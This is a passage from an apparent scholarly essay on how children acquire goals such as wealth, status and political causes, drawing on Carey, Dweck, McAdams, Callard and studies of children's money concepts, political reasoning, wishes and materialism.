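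Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, tried to answer him in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Her main example is counting. Babies can track three or four separate objects and tell roughly which of two large collections is bigger, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. At about two, many children learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five" as if it were a nursery rhyme. Such a child may hand over one toy when asked for one, but she grabs a few when asked for two or five. Several months later she understands "two", and after several more, "three". At around three and a half or four, she notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object, and she can then use the whole list to count.

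Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The child first learns a set of words as placeholders, knowing how they relate to one another but little about what most of them mean. She uses abilities she already has to give meaning to the first few, then works out the rest by an analogy between the order of the words and the sizes of the collections. In Carey's view, the child ends up with a concept she couldn't have built from those she had before.

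In other cases a child has to split an old concept. Carey describes young children who have a single idea of heaviness that combines weight and density, and who say that a tiny piece of polystyrene weighs nothing. Similarly, a child might want to be important while having a single idea of importance that includes being rich, in charge and admired. It would be a mistake to ask whether she really wanted wealth or status, because she couldn't yet distinguish them.

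Critics doubt that the crucial step in counting works as Carey says. Lance Rips and his colleagues pointed out that a pattern in the first few numbers doesn't determine how the list continues. As far as a child can tell, the numbers could start again after ten, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. She may therefore need some idea of an unending sequence before she can draw the right conclusion. In 2012, Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found that many children who could count out the right number of objects didn't understand that adding one object always takes them to the next number word. What looks like a single change may therefore be several smaller ones over a long period.

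If Carey is right, a child can't want something under a description she lacks the concepts to understand. This supports the first claim of the concept-gated account but not the second, that the goal depends little on earlier wants. A four-year-old who has just understood the number seven doesn't start wanting seven of everything. If she asks for seven biscuits, it is because she already liked biscuits.

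Placeholders also complicate the idea that a child must acquire a concept before she can have a goal that depends on it. An eight-year-old girl may say that she is going to university because everyone in her family goes. She knows only that it comes after school and before a job, but she might still work harder at her reading because her parents say that universities care about it. She has a goal, since she has a plan and will change her methods to carry it out, but what other people know largely determines what that goal refers to. Under Carey's theory, she can have this goal long before she understands what university is for.

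### Old needs and later selves

Carol Dweck's *From needs to goals and representations* (2017) starts with what children need, whereas the theories of Piaget, Vygotsky and Carey are mainly about what children can think. Dweck lists three basic psychological needs that babies already have: acceptance by other people, a reasonably predictable world, and competence. Pairs of these later combine into needs for trust (acceptance and predictability), control (predictability and competence), and self-esteem or status (acceptance and competence). She adds a need for self-coherence, the sense that one knows who one is and that the world makes sense.

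In Dweck's theory, the need for status develops from earlier needs, but only after the child has acquired some idea of herself. A baby can enjoy her mother's smile and the discovery that kicking makes a mobile move, but she can't yet want other people to think highly of her for being good at something, because that requires seeing herself as someone others judge.

The theory then describes how needs turn into particular goals. As people pursue goals that serve their needs, they form beliefs, emotional memories and tendencies to act, which Dweck abbreviates as BEATs. These influence which goals they choose next. Suppose a father notices his daughter most when she beats her brother at something. She may come to believe that people love winners, to dread coming second and to avoid contests she could lose. At a new school, she looks for a subject in which she can be top of the class. When she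 later understands what it is to be rich, she sees wealth as another way to be top.

Temperament affects this process too. Shy or fearful children, for example, may have a stronger need for predictability, according to the American Psychological Association's press release on the theory. So a fearful girl might want money as savings to protect her from surprises, while her bolder sister, who has learned the same facts about money, might want it to buy a bigger house than their cousins have.

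This is a version of the mixed account. The needs for acceptance, predictability and competence continue from infancy, but a child can't have the goal of being rich until she has a concept of wealth, and the need for status has a separate prerequisite. The BEATs connect the old needs with the new goals. Needs this broad worsen the mixed account's problem with hindsight, since a need for control, for status or for a coherent identity could each explain why someone became a banker. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure a child's needs, and her beliefs about how to satisfy them, before she learned the concept.

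The psychologist Dan McAdams describes a different kind of sequence, in which the self acquires new layers. At two or three, children are social actors who recognise themselves and have a characteristic way of behaving, such as being cheerful or easily upset. At about seven to nine, they become motivated agents, who see themselves as having goals and plans and judge themselves partly by how well they are doing. Between about fifteen and twenty-five, they become authors, who connect their past, present and expected future in a story about who they are.

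McAdams's second stage concerns goals that a child can treat as part of herself. It can't be the beginning of goals in general, because the preschoolers in Klossek and colleagues' cartoon experiment already acted for the sake of outcomes. The actor's temperament is largely continuous with infancy and persists when the later layers, the agent and the author, appear. To become an agent, a child needs some understanding of her own intentions, and to become an author she needs some idea of a whole life. Tilmann Habermas and Cybèle de Silveira (2008) asked people aged eight, twelve, sixteen and twenty to tell the story of their lives. The older participants explained much more about how one event had led to another and how their experiences had changed them.

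A woman of thirty may say that she has wanted to be rich since the winter her parents couldn't pay for heating. She may remember that winter accurately but have connected it to her goal only at nineteen, when she was deciding what to study. The story may then have strengthened the goal by making it part of who she is. McAdams's theory gives a reason to be careful with adults' accounts of where their goals came from, because part of what people do as authors of their own life stories is make their lives seem continuous.

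### Wanting to want something

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who try to acquire a value before they understand it. One example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which currently bores her. It is unclear what reason she has to sit through a symphony if she doesn't value the music, but if she already valued it properly, she would hardly need the class.

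Callard thinks that a student who takes a music course because she wants to love music would feel she had failed if she got a good mark but the music still bored her, so she must want more than the credit. She acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she hasn't fully grasped. Part of the reason appeals to the person she is now. She might promise herself chocolate if she stays awake, try to please the teacher or imagine herself as a cultivated person. The rest is the value of the music itself, which she grasps only dimly but expects to understand better as she listens.

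At first, MacIntyre's young chess player differs from this student because he wants only the sweets. He becomes an aspirant in Callard's sense when he begins to suspect that the game has something worth having and plays partly to find out what it is.

Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition. An ambitious person pursues something whose value she can already appreciate, such as money, power or fame. This distinction suggests a division among the four goals. A ten-year-old who understands what wealth is can probably see why someone would like to be rich, but she may know what a surgeon does and still have little idea why a person would love the work. Learning the concept could be enough to make wealth attractive to her, while she might also need years of practice to appreciate a vocation or a cause.

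If the music student only wanted people to admire her taste, she should be just as happy to learn a few clever remarks and fake it. Many real students probably want both to appreciate music and to be admired, and might find it hard to say how much of their effort depends on each. Callard argues that it can be rational to work towards a value in this way, but her argument doesn't establish how many children do. Her account also doesn't predict a sudden onset, since the student's love of music may develop over years even though she didn't start with a smaller version of it.

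### A concept by itself moves nobody

Children can learn a concept without acquiring a goal that involves it, just as most people who understand what a bishop does have never wanted to be one. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone can't move anyone to act, and his followers can make the same objection to these theories. If two children learn the same concept and only one acquires the goal, the concept can't explain the difference. On their view, the child who acquired the goal must have had some older motive, as McDougall's boys did when they dug up the stump.

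Thomas Nagel gave one reply in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He agreed that someone who acts on purpose must in some sense want to, but denied that the want always comes first. Suppose a young woman realises that she will need money when she is old, and starts to save. Nagel would say that recognising this reason can give her the desire to save, even if she had no earlier desire to provide for her old age. A follower of Hume would answer that she always had a general desire for her own comfort. Observation can't easily settle which of them is right.

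Vygotsky didn't think reason alone was enough either. Kellogg and Veresov quote a note on Spinoza in which he wrote that only a stronger passion can overcome a passion, and described this stronger passion as "reason that has become a passion". They take it to mean that a concept has to become a passion before it can shape an adolescent's personality. On this reading, understanding an idea isn't enough to move people, but it remains unexplained how a concept becomes a passion, or why this happens to some people who understand it and not to others.

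A better reply is that an older motive exists but may explain only part of the new goal. Nearly everyone wants acceptance, but one person seeks it in a monastery, another in a trading firm and a third in a revolutionary party. If the motive is equally compatible with all three, it explains why they wanted something but not why they wanted those particular things, which would have to be explained by what they had learned and whom they had met. A more specific motive, such as a wish to come out ahead of other people, may already favour the trading firm. The objection is therefore strong against the view that concepts create motivation from nothing, but much weaker against the view that they give it most of its direction.

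Testing whether a goal outlasts its original reward can't show how much the older motive directed the person toward that goal. If a student keeps campaigning for land reform after her friends stop admiring her for it, she no longer depends on their admiration. But as with Allport's sailor, this doesn't show how the goal began, and she might never have joined the campaign without that admiration.

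### One gate or many

The other objection is to Piaget and Inhelder's claim that a general change in reasoning makes ideals and life plans possible. Many adults who fail tests of formal operations have careers, and some have devoted their lives to political causes, so wanting these things can't require the ability to pass those tests.

In a 1972 paper, Piaget revised his view, suggesting that all normal people reach formal operations by about twenty, but in different fields, according to their abilities and their work. *Psychoanalytic Perspectives on Puberty and Adolescence* quotes his admission in that paper that "We know as yet very little" about the years between adolescence and adulthood. A mechanic might reason formally about why an engine won't start but fail a test that uses chemicals. Richard De Lisi and Joanne Staudt (1980) tested the idea on students of physics, political science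 and English, using the pendulum problem, a problem about politics and one about literary style. The students tended to reason best in their own subject.

A defender of the concept-gated account can therefore give up the single gate but keep the idea that each goal requires its own concepts, which makes the account's predictions more precise. A farmer's daughter who has watched her parents borrow against the harvest may understand debt at nine, when a doctor's son of the same age does not. If the concept matters, she should be able to want to be free of debt before he can, even if they do equally well on pendulum problems. Defenders would still have to list the concepts for each goal in advance, as they do for money.

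De Lisi and Staudt's results also do not show whether concepts come before goals. The political science students may have become interested in politics because they understood it, or come to understand it because they were already interested. Children also learn a lot about things they care about, such as dinosaurs or football. Interest and understanding can each increase the other, as when a girl's interest in money leads her to learn about interest rates, which makes her want to invest. Her progress could look smooth even if every new goal required a new concept, so observing her would not be enough to distinguish the gradual account from the concept-gated one.

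## Interviews on when children understand money, rank and politics

If interest and understanding strengthen each other, we can only tell which came first by finding the age at which each appears. Psychologists have mostly studied when understanding appears, by interviewing children, and few interviewers asked what the children wanted. A typical interviewer asks five-year-olds and eight-year-olds where money comes from and compares their answers. This gives rough ages at which children can explain what change is, where wages come from or why there are laws.

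### How to question a five-year-old

Much of this research used Piaget's clinical interview, in which the interviewer starts with a prepared question and bases each later question on the child's previous answer. If a girl says the shopkeeper hands back coins because he is nice, the interviewer might ask whether a nasty shopkeeper would do it too, or mention another child who thinks he has to. Piaget used such challenges to separate what children believed from what they had made up on the spot or picked up from the wording of the question. A child should keep a real belief when mildly challenged, and it should fit the rest of what she says.

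This method takes time and works only if the child is at ease. Linton (1987), in *Economic Cognition Among Scottish Primary School Pupils*, rejected it for both reasons, but thought a questionnaire too rigid for small children. Instead, he asked 60 pupils aged five, eight and eleven a list of questions, with room to follow up. For each question, he grouped similar answers within each age group into categories and counted them. When he asked why customers pay, a common answer was that not paying would be stealing. Some children could list several things the shopkeeper does with the money, such as putting it in the till or taking it to the bank. A more advanced answer would connect these actions, for example by explaining that the takings pay for new stock.

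Researchers call such categories levels or stages when they run from simple to complex and older children give more of the complex answers. This reasoning is circular if a researcher ranks an answer as advanced because older children give it, since the ranking then guarantees that older children give more advanced answers.

In 1951 the American sociologists Strauss and Schuessler, in *Socialization, Logical Reasoning, and Concept Development in the Child*, tested whether tasks about money form an order of difficulty, using a method that doesn't depend on age. They had children name coins, say which coins were worth more and make change. If the tasks form an order, a child who manages a hard one should also manage every easier one, so you can tell from her total score which ones she passed. The test measures the share of answers that the totals predict correctly. For example, if ten children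 each try five tasks and four of the 50 answers break the pattern, the share is 46 out of 50, or 0.92. Strauss and Schuessler got more than 0.90 for each of their three sets of tasks and 0.87 for all three together, and working-class and middle-class children followed nearly the same order. These figures are weaker evidence of an order than they look, because results on a task that nearly every child passes are easy to predict whether or not the tasks form an order.

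Even a perfect result would describe children on a single day. It would show that hardly anyone can make change without being able to name coins. Finding out whether each child learned to name coins first requires interviewing the same children again. A child who drops to a lower level, or skips one, counts against the order. Linton interviewed ten children from his two younger groups again after three years. A gap that long can reveal that a child has gone backwards but not that she has skipped a level, since she could have passed through it between interviews.

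The best-known studies compared different children at each age, which can mislead if the groups differ in more than age. Val Burris, for example, interviewed three age groups in New Jersey. According to Linton, the two younger groups came mostly from white middle-class areas of Princeton, and the oldest from a mostly black working-class school in Trenton. Some of what looks like development between the ages of eight and eleven could therefore be a difference between the two towns.

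### Any coin buys anything

Strauss published four papers on children and money between 1950 and 1954, based on interviews with 141 children aged four to thirteen. In *Children's Conceptions of Money*, the sociologist Howard Becker writes that Strauss began with test questions but found the children's answers so interesting that he wrote new questions about how a sweet shop works. *Socialização econômica*, a review of this research (Lauer-Leite, Magalhães and colleagues, 2010), reports that the 1952 paper sorted 66 children aged four to eleven into nine levels. Children at the lowest level thought money could buy anything.

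When these children played shop, they matched coins to objects. A customer who handed over two coins might get two coins back. One boy, Peter, paid two pennies for a large sweet and wandered off. When he remembered that it cost a quarter, he rushed back with one and took back his pennies. At about five and a half, children knew that customer and shopkeeper both hand over money, but they treated this as a custom, like shaking hands. A year later they could explain that money passes from the customer to the shopkeeper to the maker, and that things are worth a particular amount.

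Children found profit harder to understand. The interviewers asked about a sweet that a shopkeeper buys for three cents and sells for five. One child thought the shopkeeper charged more because he needed the money, and added, "In a way it's not fair, but in a way it is." Another thought customers paid the higher price only because they didn't know about the lower one.

Kurt Danziger found a similar order in a study published in 1958, for which he asked 41 pupils aged five to eight at a Melbourne school about rich and poor people, the uses of money and what a boss does. Linton reports that at the simplest level of understanding the children saw paying as a ritual, and at a later one as an exchange in which each side gets something. Some knew that people receive money for working and that the boss hands it over, but they didn't connect these facts. They thought the boss had simply chosen to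 be the boss, and they didn't know where he got the money. Linton doubts that any of the 41 understood that it came from selling what the workers made.

The Italian psychologists Anna Emilia Berti and Anna Silvia Bombi interviewed 100 children aged three to eight. The *Developing financial consciousness reader* lists the six levels they found in children's ideas about paying. At first a child doesn't recognise money or know that people pay. Next she knows that people must pay, but thinks any money will do. She then learns that some money is worth more, and later that a customer may not have enough. At the fifth level she thinks the customer must hand over the exact price, so a large note can't buy something small. She understands change only at the sixth level. Most of the children under five also saw no connection between work and money. Some children between four and six did see a connection,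 but thought that only their own father got paid.

Berti later combined the results of several studies into a description of the typical child, summarised here from Lauer-Leite and colleagues. She warned against taking the ages literally.

| Age | Paying and prices | Where money comes from | Shops and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | Customers need money, but any money will do | The bank, factory or office, for anyone who fetches it | The shopkeeper makes or grows what he sells, or buys it from another shopkeeper |
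| 6 to 7 | Some coins and notes are worth more; change is still confusing | A first, vague link with work | Useful, large or beautiful things cost more |
| 7 to 10 | The child understands change | Work; the bank holds what other people have deposited | The boss gives orders and pays the workers |
| Over 10 | The price covers making and selling the thing | Wages come out of sales | Shops, workers and banks belong to one system |

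These interviews suggest that children may begin by overestimating what money can buy. At four, a girl thinks a coin buys anything, and she spends the next few years learning what it won't buy. The gradual account predicts the opposite, that her wish for sweets widens into a wish for money in general as she finds out what else coins can buy. At four she also doesn't know why the shopkeeper accepts the coin, so saying she wants money to have everything in the shop doesn't show that she sees it as a general means of exchange.

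Some of the children Strauss and Schuessler describe wouldn't treat two nickels as interchangeable, because one was their own and the other was somebody else's. A child like this wants her nickel roughly the way she wants her teddy bear, and doesn't yet want it as money.

To have the concept of money, a child must at least know that people accept money because others will accept it from them. The children Strauss interviewed came close to this at about six and a half, when they described how money travels. If that age is roughly right, a ten-year-old with a full money box could be saving with this concept in mind, but a five-year-old buying sweets probably couldn't yet want money in that way. Experience can shift these ages, since children who trade in markets are typically better at practical sums than schoolchildren of the same age.

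Unlike some other interviewers, Sutton found little progress with age. In the early 1960s, she asked 85 schoolchildren in Georgia, from the first to the sixth grade, twelve questions about money and banks. Linton reports that in 63 per cent of their replies the children only named something and showed little grasp of its economic meaning. Older children of higher intelligence did tend to moralise. Sutton's categories may have been too coarse to show what the older children had learned, but her results still suggest that neat levels of understanding depend partly on how researchers sort the answers.

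Nearly all these children were talking about coins and notes. King and colleagues point out that most research on children and money is still about cash, and that nobody knows whether children learn about electronic money in the same order. A child whose parents pay by phone may never see anyone receive change. She might notice sooner that one means of payment works in every shop, but take longer to notice that the money runs out.

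Researchers at the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano held group discussions with 200 children aged six to ten in northern Italy for *Naïve Economic Theories in Italian Primary School Children* (2026). The children's ideas moved unevenly from concrete things and rules towards a connected system, and they understood something of cards, digital money and cryptocurrencies early on. Rural children linked money to ethical and communal values, while children in towns talked more about electronic payments, success and consumption. Children in a group hear one another's answers, so the discussions can't show when any one child acquired a concept.

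*Children's economic socialization* (Leiser, Sevón and Lévy, 1990) compared children aged eight, eleven and fourteen in ten countries. Lauer-Leite and colleagues describe a related comparison of twelve countries. Children's understanding of banks, taxes and profit developed in stages, though culture strongly influenced it. Their beliefs about wealth, poverty and inequality varied much more from place to place. Two children can understand profit equally well while one admires the shopkeeper and the other thinks he is cheating people. Adults' values may differ between countries in the same way.

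### The family on the ladder

Children notice quite early that people differ in wealth. Toddlers respond differently to people who own more, and preschoolers can match rich people to large houses and fancy cars. To find out whether a child knows where her own family stands, researchers show her a picture of a ladder, explain that the people with the most money are at the top and those with the least are at the bottom, and ask where her family belongs.

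Young children tend to rank their families near the top of society. King and colleagues report that in countries including India, Argentina and the United States, children's rankings don't correlate with measures such as their parents' income until about age ten. As children get older, they rank their families lower and more accurately.

We can't tell from a single placement whether a younger child gets this wrong out of ignorance or wishful thinking. A seven-year-old may not know what her parents earn, may know only families much like her own, or may misunderstand the ladder. Or she may put her family at the top because she would like it to be there, in which case she already cares about being rich.

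King and colleagues also suspect that the ladder may miss some of what younger children know. Children living in poverty can explain its effects more accurately than middle-class children can, although they seldom call themselves poor. Young children who think their families have less share more with poorer children, so their answers on the ladder seem to mean something to them, even if those answers don't match the family's income.

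Age alone doesn't make children's placements on the ladder accurate. In Indigenous communities in Ecuador that deal with the wider economy, placements fall and become more realistic as children get older, as they do elsewhere, but in more isolated communities they don't. Children there may have little chance to learn how their families compare with others, or the ladder may not describe how people there think about standing.

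Income is also an unusually hard kind of rank for children to judge, because they rarely see it. Becker describes a 1987 study in which Passuth found that children divided one another into "big kids" and "little kids". The big kids gave orders, left the little kids out and beat them at games. The little kids disliked this but accepted it as legitimate, and they disapproved of anyone who acted too old for their age. These children clearly had an idea of rank, and it was closer to dominance than to prestige. If children have an idea like this years before they can place their families on the ladder, their existing interest in rank could later extend to wealth, as the mixed account predicts.

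### A thousand people on an island

The best-known interviews about politics began with a story in which a thousand people leave their country and found a new society on a Pacific island (Education Week, 1982). The interviewers then asked what laws the society should have and who should decide. An eleven-year-old could answer these questions without knowing how Congress works.

Joseph Adelson and Robert O'Neil used this method for a paper published in 1966. They interviewed 120 young people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, 30 each at ages eleven, thirteen, fifteen and eighteen. Each interview lasted between an hour and an hour and a half. Notes for a university course, *Adleson & O'Neil (1966) Growth of Political Ideas in Adolescence* (2008), summarize the findings. The eleven-year-olds thought of government as a person and might call it "he". They thought it existed to do things to or for individuals,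 mainly to stop people from behaving badly. The thirteen-year-olds put more stress on the good that government does but still found it hard to think about society as a whole.

At around fifteen, the young people began to consider the long-term effects of a law, and to work out what to do in a particular case from a general principle such as the right to property. Older participants, for example, were more likely to support a law keeping children in school until sixteen, and more aware that the community needs educated people. To set a practical benefit against a value, Adelson and O'Neil also asked about a law that would require men over 45 to have a yearly medical check. A younger child may think only of the men's health, while someone with a firm idea of individual liberty may object that the government has no right to compel them.

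A third of the participants had superior IQs, but intelligence made no significant difference to how their sense of community developed. If better reasoning in general produced the change, the more intelligent participants should have changed sooner. Perhaps the change depends on a kind of reasoning that IQ tests don't measure, or perhaps even clever young people need several more years of dealing with schools, employers and the police.

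Adelson extended the work to West Germany and Britain and found the same shift from persons to institutions, with only slight differences between the countries. By 1971, when he published *The Political Imagination of the Young Adolescent*, he and his colleagues had interviewed about 450 young people and had questioned about fifty at more than one age. By 1982 the total had reached 780.

These results fit the concept-gated account of political causes, since an eleven-year-old who thinks of government as a man can hardly want to change the system. But people can pursue a cause with less abstract ideas than those of Adelson's older participants. Other researchers gave a similar task to 93 high-school students, some of them left-wing activists. The activists weren't clearly more committed to abstract principles than their classmates, and looking for the most abstract answers would not have identified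 them. Like much younger children, they imagined a small society of people they might know and were concerned with basic needs. They may have understood institutions but preferred to do without them.

Robert Hess and Judith Torney's *The Development of Political Attitudes in Children* (1967) draws on questionnaires from about 12,000 American schoolchildren in grades two to eight, aged about seven to fourteen. The youngest already felt strongly attached to their country and thought of the President as a good and powerful man who would help them. When asked to choose the pictures that best showed what government is, younger children tended to pick President Kennedy or George Washington, and older ones Congress or voting. Adelson found the same change from persons to institutions, but the children in this survey were attached to their country before they made that change.

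Sears and Levy's *Childhood and Adult Political Development* connects early research of this kind with a concern about how people come to trust political authority, which helps explain why the researchers asked more about loyalty than reasoning. In New Haven, Fred Greenstein found that about six in ten nine-year-olds called themselves Republicans or Democrats, though few knew much about either party. A nine-year-old can want the Republicans to win much as she wants her football team to win. If she later learns what the party stands for and works for it, her loyalty will have come before most of the concepts, which is a problem for the view that the concepts give the goal its direction.

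Political knowledge can also appear earlier than the island interviews suggest. Jan van Deth, Simone Abendschön and Meike Vollmar (2011) gave picture-based questionnaires to more than 700 children in Mannheim at the beginning and end of their first year at school. The six- and seven-year-olds already had some political knowledge and opinions, and they knew more by the end of the year. This is consistent with Adelson's findings, because recognising a politician or a political problem in a picture is much easier than explaining how a thousand strangers should govern themselves.

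### Knowing without saying

Interviews show when a child can explain something, which may be some time after she first understands it. Adults also have trouble explaining what they know. Becker mentions the sociologist Marjorie DeVault, who found that women who fed their families could barely describe how they weighed up prices, what was in the cupboard and what everyone would eat, although they did it constantly. Similarly, a seven-year-old may know that shops everywhere will take her money but be unable to say why.

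Interviews can date a concept too late, because children may understand it before they can explain it, and this affects the dispute about goals. Suppose a girl understands at seven that money buys nearly anything, starts saving soon afterwards and can explain the idea only at nine. An interviewer would conclude that she wanted money about two years before she had the concept, which would wrongly support the gradual account. Interviews can also date a concept too early when children repeat adult words that they don't yet understand, as some of Strauss's did. The order in which concepts appear is more reliable than the ages. If children explain change well before they explain profit, they probably understood change first too, unless profit is much harder to put into words.

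Strauss thought that children forget they ever saw things differently, because each new idea changes the meaning of the old ones. So asking the girl at ten when she started wanting money wouldn't help, because she would answer about money as she now understands it. His nine levels also make it doubtful that she acquired the concept at one moment.

Strauss and Schuessler argued that needs and interests affect what a child perceives only after she has learned the relevant concepts, and that psychologists shouldn't credit children with adult motives that depend on concepts the children lack. But they had tested only whether children could name coins and make change, so they had no evidence about whether a later desire for money grows out of earlier desires.

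Sutton first asked the Georgia schoolchildren whether they liked to earn money, but she sorted their replies by how well they understood economics. *Money*, a study of word associations, found that five- and six-year-olds had many associations with the word, mostly about what money does rather than whether it is good or bad. These associations show that the children were familiar with money, but they don't measure how much the children wanted it.

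In *Monetary Awareness in Children*, Grunberg and Anthony measured both interest in money and understanding of it in 134 children aged three to eleven. They measured interest with a memory task and by having the children choose a favourite item. They measured understanding by asking the children to choose between a hundred pennies and a dollar bill and explain why. Both interest and understanding rose markedly between the ages of five and seven. Either could have increased the other, or starting school, which most children do at about this age, could have increased both. To find out which came first, researchers would have to test the same children every few months from about four to eight.

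## Surveys of what children say they want at different ages

Psychologists have been asking children what they want since at least the 1930s. Some ask each child for a single wish and sort the answers afterwards. This lets children name things no adult had thought of, but the researcher then has to decide what each child meant. Others ask children to choose between preset options, which shows what they would give up to get something, but only if it is on the list.

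### One wish

In 1933 Arthur Jersild, Frances Markey and Catherine Jersild published a study of the fears, dreams and wishes of 400 children aged five to twelve in the New York area. Given one wish, the younger children mostly asked for a particular object, such as a toy. Older children more often asked for something broader, and sometimes for something that would help other people.

A few years later Franziska Baumgarten-Tramer asked 1,059 Swiss children aged seven to fifteen for their greatest wish and what they would do for the person who granted it. She was studying gratitude, and *The Wishes and Expression of Gratitude of Youth* (Tudge and colleagues, 2015) notes that she reported how the children would give thanks but not what they had wished for. Tudge's group put both questions to 358 children aged seven to fourteen in a city in the south-eastern United States, and separated wishes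 for an immediate pleasure, such as a toy, from wishes for the child's own future and wishes for the welfare of others.

Among the seven- to ten-year-olds, 56 per cent wished for an immediate pleasure, 36 per cent for something in their own future and 8 per cent for other people's welfare. Among the eleven- to fourteen-year-olds, the shares were 24, 55 and 21 per cent. The change was fairly steady from one year of age to the next. But these were different children at each age, so the averages can't show whether individual children changed gradually.

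Some of the difference may come from the scoring. About a fifth of the children wrote more than one answer to a question, and the researchers counted only the most advanced one. A boy who wished for a puppy and an end to war would count as wishing for the welfare of others. If older children write longer lists, this rule understates how often they wish for things like puppies. Only about 40 per cent of the children approached took part, because many parents never returned the consent form.

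Children's wishes may change with age because they get better at understanding what other people want, which could also explain their answers about gratitude. One child who wished to become a professional basketball player offered his benefactor a signed basketball, which he would have liked himself. Older children more often offered something the benefactor would want. In both age groups, children who wished for other people's welfare did this more often than those who wished for an immediate pleasure (70 against 40 per cent in the older group).

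But the link between wishes and thanks is much less regular elsewhere. *The development of gratitude in seven societies* (Mendonça, Merçon-Vargas and colleagues, 2018) compared 2,265 children who had answered the same questions in seven countries. In Brazil, China and Russia, but not in Guatemala, South Korea, Turkey or the American sample, children who wished for immediate pleasures were more likely to offer the benefactor something they would like themselves. If a single ability produced both answers, the link should have appeared in most of these countries.

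The decline in wishes for immediate pleasures has held up better. *Wishes, gratitude, and spending preferences in Russian children* (Mokrova, Mercon-Vargas and Tudge, 2018) found that younger children wished more for immediate gratification and older ones more for their own future. About one child in six wished for other people's welfare. Consistent with this, these children also said they would give more to charity if they received some money.

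Older children weren't always more generous, though. In *Expressions of Gratitude, Wishes, and Spending Preferences Among Chinese Children and Adolescents*, a study of 520 children aged seven to fourteen, the older ones planned to spend less of an imaginary sum on other people. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, older children were more eager to save such a sum and less willing to give it to the poor. Adolescents may wish for an end to poverty partly because wishing doesn't require them to give up money they would rather keep.

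### "I want to be rich"

Researchers who sort children's wishes have to decide how to classify a wish for money. UNC Greensboro (2016), reporting on a later survey by Tudge's group, grouped money with toys, games and pets as things a child wants immediately for herself, and grouped a good job with doing well at school as things she wants for her future. UNC Greensboro's *What We've Discovered* summarises the result by saying that wishes for material things such as money or toys decline with age.

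Sorting wishes this way hides the change that matters most for the origin of the adult goal. A girl might wish for money at seven to buy a particular doll, and at thirteen so that she never has to depend on anyone. Both wishes count as material, although only the second is about money as a general means. The share of children who want to be wealthy could rise while the share who make material wishes falls because fewer ask for dolls.

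A young child can also say "I want to be rich" without meaning what an adult would mean. She may be repeating something her brother said because it makes people laugh, or she may mean something much simpler. Kappes (2023) found that children as young as four associate buying something with feeling relatively rich, so a four-year-old who says she wants to be rich may mean that she wants to buy a toy. The preschoolers studied by King and colleagues thought the bank would hand out more money on request, so they would have no reason to plan for wealth.

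An interviewer could learn more by asking whether a man with a full bank account is rich if he never buys anything, and whether anyone would be rich if everyone had the same amount of money. A child who says that the man is poor, and that everyone would be rich if they each had a hundred dollars, is probably thinking about buying things. She isn't comparing people, so she doesn't have the adult's ambition, and neither does the nine-year-old who wants to wear a lawyer's gown.

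Even a wish that a child fully understands may not be a goal. A girl can wish for her grandmother to be alive again without planning anything. Researchers who ask for a *greatest* wish also invite answers that are out of reach. A ten-year-old who has been saving for a bicycle since Easter might wish for a horse, because she already expects to get the bicycle. Her answer would show that she can think of owning a horse and would like to, but it would leave out the bicycle she is working toward.

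### Things that make me happy

Chaplin and John (2007), in *Growing up in a Material World*, studied materialism, which they defined as valuing possessions as a way to become happy or improve one's image. They used a less direct method because they thought a statement such as "Money can buy happiness" might mean different things to an eight-year-old and a teenager, and that older teenagers would know which answer sounded better. They gave 150 children and teenagers in St Paul, Minnesota, a hundred labels and pictures, twenty each for hobbies, people, sports, achievements and material things. The participants used these to make a collage answering the question "What makes me happy?", and could add cards of their own. Chaplin and John considered participants more materialistic if their collages contained more material things.

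The collages contained an average of 27 to 29 items at every age, but 12- and 13-year-olds chose nearly twice as many material things as 8- and 9-year-olds. The 16- to 18-year-olds chose fewer than the 12- and 13-year-olds. When Chaplin and John made everyone throw away half of their collage, the youngest group kept an average of 0.9 material things, the middle group 2.9 and the oldest 1.4.

Self-esteem followed the opposite course, falling from 3.34 on a scale from 1 to 4 at ages eight and nine to 3.00 at twelve and thirteen, then rising to 3.24 in the oldest group. Chaplin and John concluded that children who start to doubt themselves turn to possessions to feel better, and need them less when their confidence returns.

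If so, age should make little difference among children with equal self-esteem, but most of the difference remained. On a standardised scale, the effect of age on the rise in materialism was 0.47 before Chaplin and John allowed for self-esteem and 0.40 afterwards. For the later decline, the effect shrank from 0.26 to 0.18. They describe self-esteem as fully explaining the decline because 0.18 was no longer statistically significant, but about two-thirds of the effect remained. Self-esteem may explain some of the effect of age, but in these figures it explains a fairly small part.

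Their experiment gives self-esteem a larger role. They repeated the procedure with 105 children and teenagers in Urbana-Champaign, Illinois. Before making a collage, some received a paper plate on which other children and adults at their classes had written eight nice things about them. Five other plates on the table, which supposedly belonged to other children, had only three compliments each. The rest of the participants got their plates after finishing their collages.

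| Age | Material things chosen, first study | Second study, collage before praise | Second study, collage after praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 12 to 13 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| 16 to 18 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 2.3 |

The praise reduced the average number of material things in a collage by five among twelve- and thirteen-year-olds, but by only one among eight- and nine-year-olds. It also raised the youngest children's self-esteem less, but this explains only part of the difference. For each point of increase in self-esteem, the number of material things fell only about half as much among the youngest children as in the two older groups.

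The mixed account predicts a difference like this. Chaplin and John argue that children don't learn until about ten or eleven that possessions carry status and that other people judge them by what they own. An eight-year-old who feels bad about herself wants to feel better, but she has no reason to want new trainers for that purpose until she understands that her classmates will judge her by them. Chaplin and John say that for a child of that age, getting the toy is usually the goal in itself. Gay and Mill, in explaining the miser, thought that people first want money as a means and later as an end. These children seem to develop in the opposite order, coming to want things as a means to self-respect only after wanting them for their own sake.

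Each group in the experiment had only 15 to 20 members, and Chaplin and John tested everyone who received the early praise before they tested the others, so anything else that changed between the sessions could have affected the collages. Compliments from friends may also have made the children think more about friends and less about clothes. Besides praising the children, the plates showed each child that she had come out well ahead of five others. Perhaps the children had wanted clothes for the status they would bring, and the plates gave them that status more easily.

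The peak isn't certain. Chaplin and John mention a 1997 study in which materialism rose steadily between the ages of seven and sixteen, and a 2003 study that found no difference between children aged nine to eleven and those aged twelve to fourteen. Money was also only one label among many, alongside jewellery, stuffed animals and a nice car, so a boy could have filled his collage with sports equipment and had no interest in being rich.

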